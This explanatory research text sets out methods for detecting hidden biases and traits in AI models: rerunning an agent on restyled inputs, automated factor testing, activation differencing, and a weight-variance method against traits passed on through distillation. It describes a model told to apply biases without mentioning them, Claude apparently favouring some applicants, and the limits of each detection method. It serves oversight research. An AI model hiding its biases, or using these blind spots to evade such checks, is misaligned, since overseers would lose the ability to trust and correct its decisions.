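Rerunning a model on changed inputs is the most direct method, and it can require fairly few extra runs. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 hotel bookings, and an overseer reruns 1,000 of them with every page in the same plain style. If the agent chose the first hotel in 45% of the original runs and 35% of the plain ones, the difference would be 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2. With 1% more runs, the overseer would have shown that the styling matters, without having to say whether the cause was a colour, a font or the spacing.

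Finding out which of these it was would take more runs. A photograph is also harder to test this way than a font, because it has no plain version. Cherep and colleagues tried making two photographs look more alike, but this is only a partial substitute.

Arcuschin and colleagues automated the choice of what to change. Their system sorts the inputs for a task, such as loan applications, into ten groups and shows a language model three from each. The model suggests factors that might affect decisions, without seeing any decisions. The system then tests each factor by adding or removing it, starting with about 200 applications and doubling the number at each stage. It stops testing a factor early if the evidence for an effect is already strong or a significant result has become very unlikely. Stopping early saves about a third of the runs that a full test would need, but detecting a small effect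 can still require a lot of data. The test that found that Claude favoured applicants from minority religions used 2,500 applications.

Testing many factors also increases the risk of false alarms, so the system divides the usual significance threshold by the number of factors. With 50 factors, each would need a *p*-value below 0.001 instead of 0.05. Some real but small influences will fail this test.

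To check the system, the researchers instructed a model to apply 40 biases without mentioning them. The system found 34. It missed the other six because the judge mistook related financial terms for mentions of the bias, not because the biases had no effect. This is good evidence that the system can confirm a suspected factor, but weaker evidence that it would propose an unexpected one.

People can add suggestions to the list, but only in words. For images, the method Lang and colleagues used on medical pictures avoids this limit by varying an image generator's internal settings and looking for a name only after finding an effect. But it requires training a generator for each kind of image, and it can find only features that the generator can vary.

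Comparing a model's activations from before and after training can reveal a change even when no one knows what it does. Blank and colleagues ran the original and trained models on the same 1,024 prompts and averaged the difference in their activations to find the direction a student had learned. This method needs few runs and no knowledge of the trait. But in ordinary training, the difference would also include everything useful the model had learned. Methods that translate activations into text could help interpret the difference, although so far they have been poor at showing which features caused a choice.

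Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, try to separate a hidden trait from useful learning. They have one teacher produce data for several tasks, train a separate copy of the student on each, and record how the weights change. A trait that the teacher passes on regardless of the task should change the weights in much the same way for each copy, while the skills for each task should change them by varying amounts. The method therefore favours directions in which the average change is large compared with its variance across tasks.

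Dividing the average change in a model's weights by its variance can reveal a small, consistent trait alongside a larger, more variable skill. For example, suppose a trait moves the weights by 1 unit on average with a variance of 0.01, while a skill moves them by 5 units with a variance of 4. The division gives 100 for the trait and 1.25 for the skill. In tests with animal preferences in a Qwen model, this method recovered the preferences without needing a description of what to look for, and removing the direction it found suppressed them with little loss of performance on the tasks.

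The extra training takes a lot of compute, and the method needs varied data from the same teacher. It would also miss a trait that only some tasks pass on. It produces a direction even when there is no hidden trait, so someone has to check what the direction does. Egan and colleagues do this by exaggerating the change until the model starts mentioning the favoured animal in unrelated replies. That works for a trait that shows up in words. A direction with no recognisable effect would remain unexplained, but developers could still remove it and measure whether the model's choices change.
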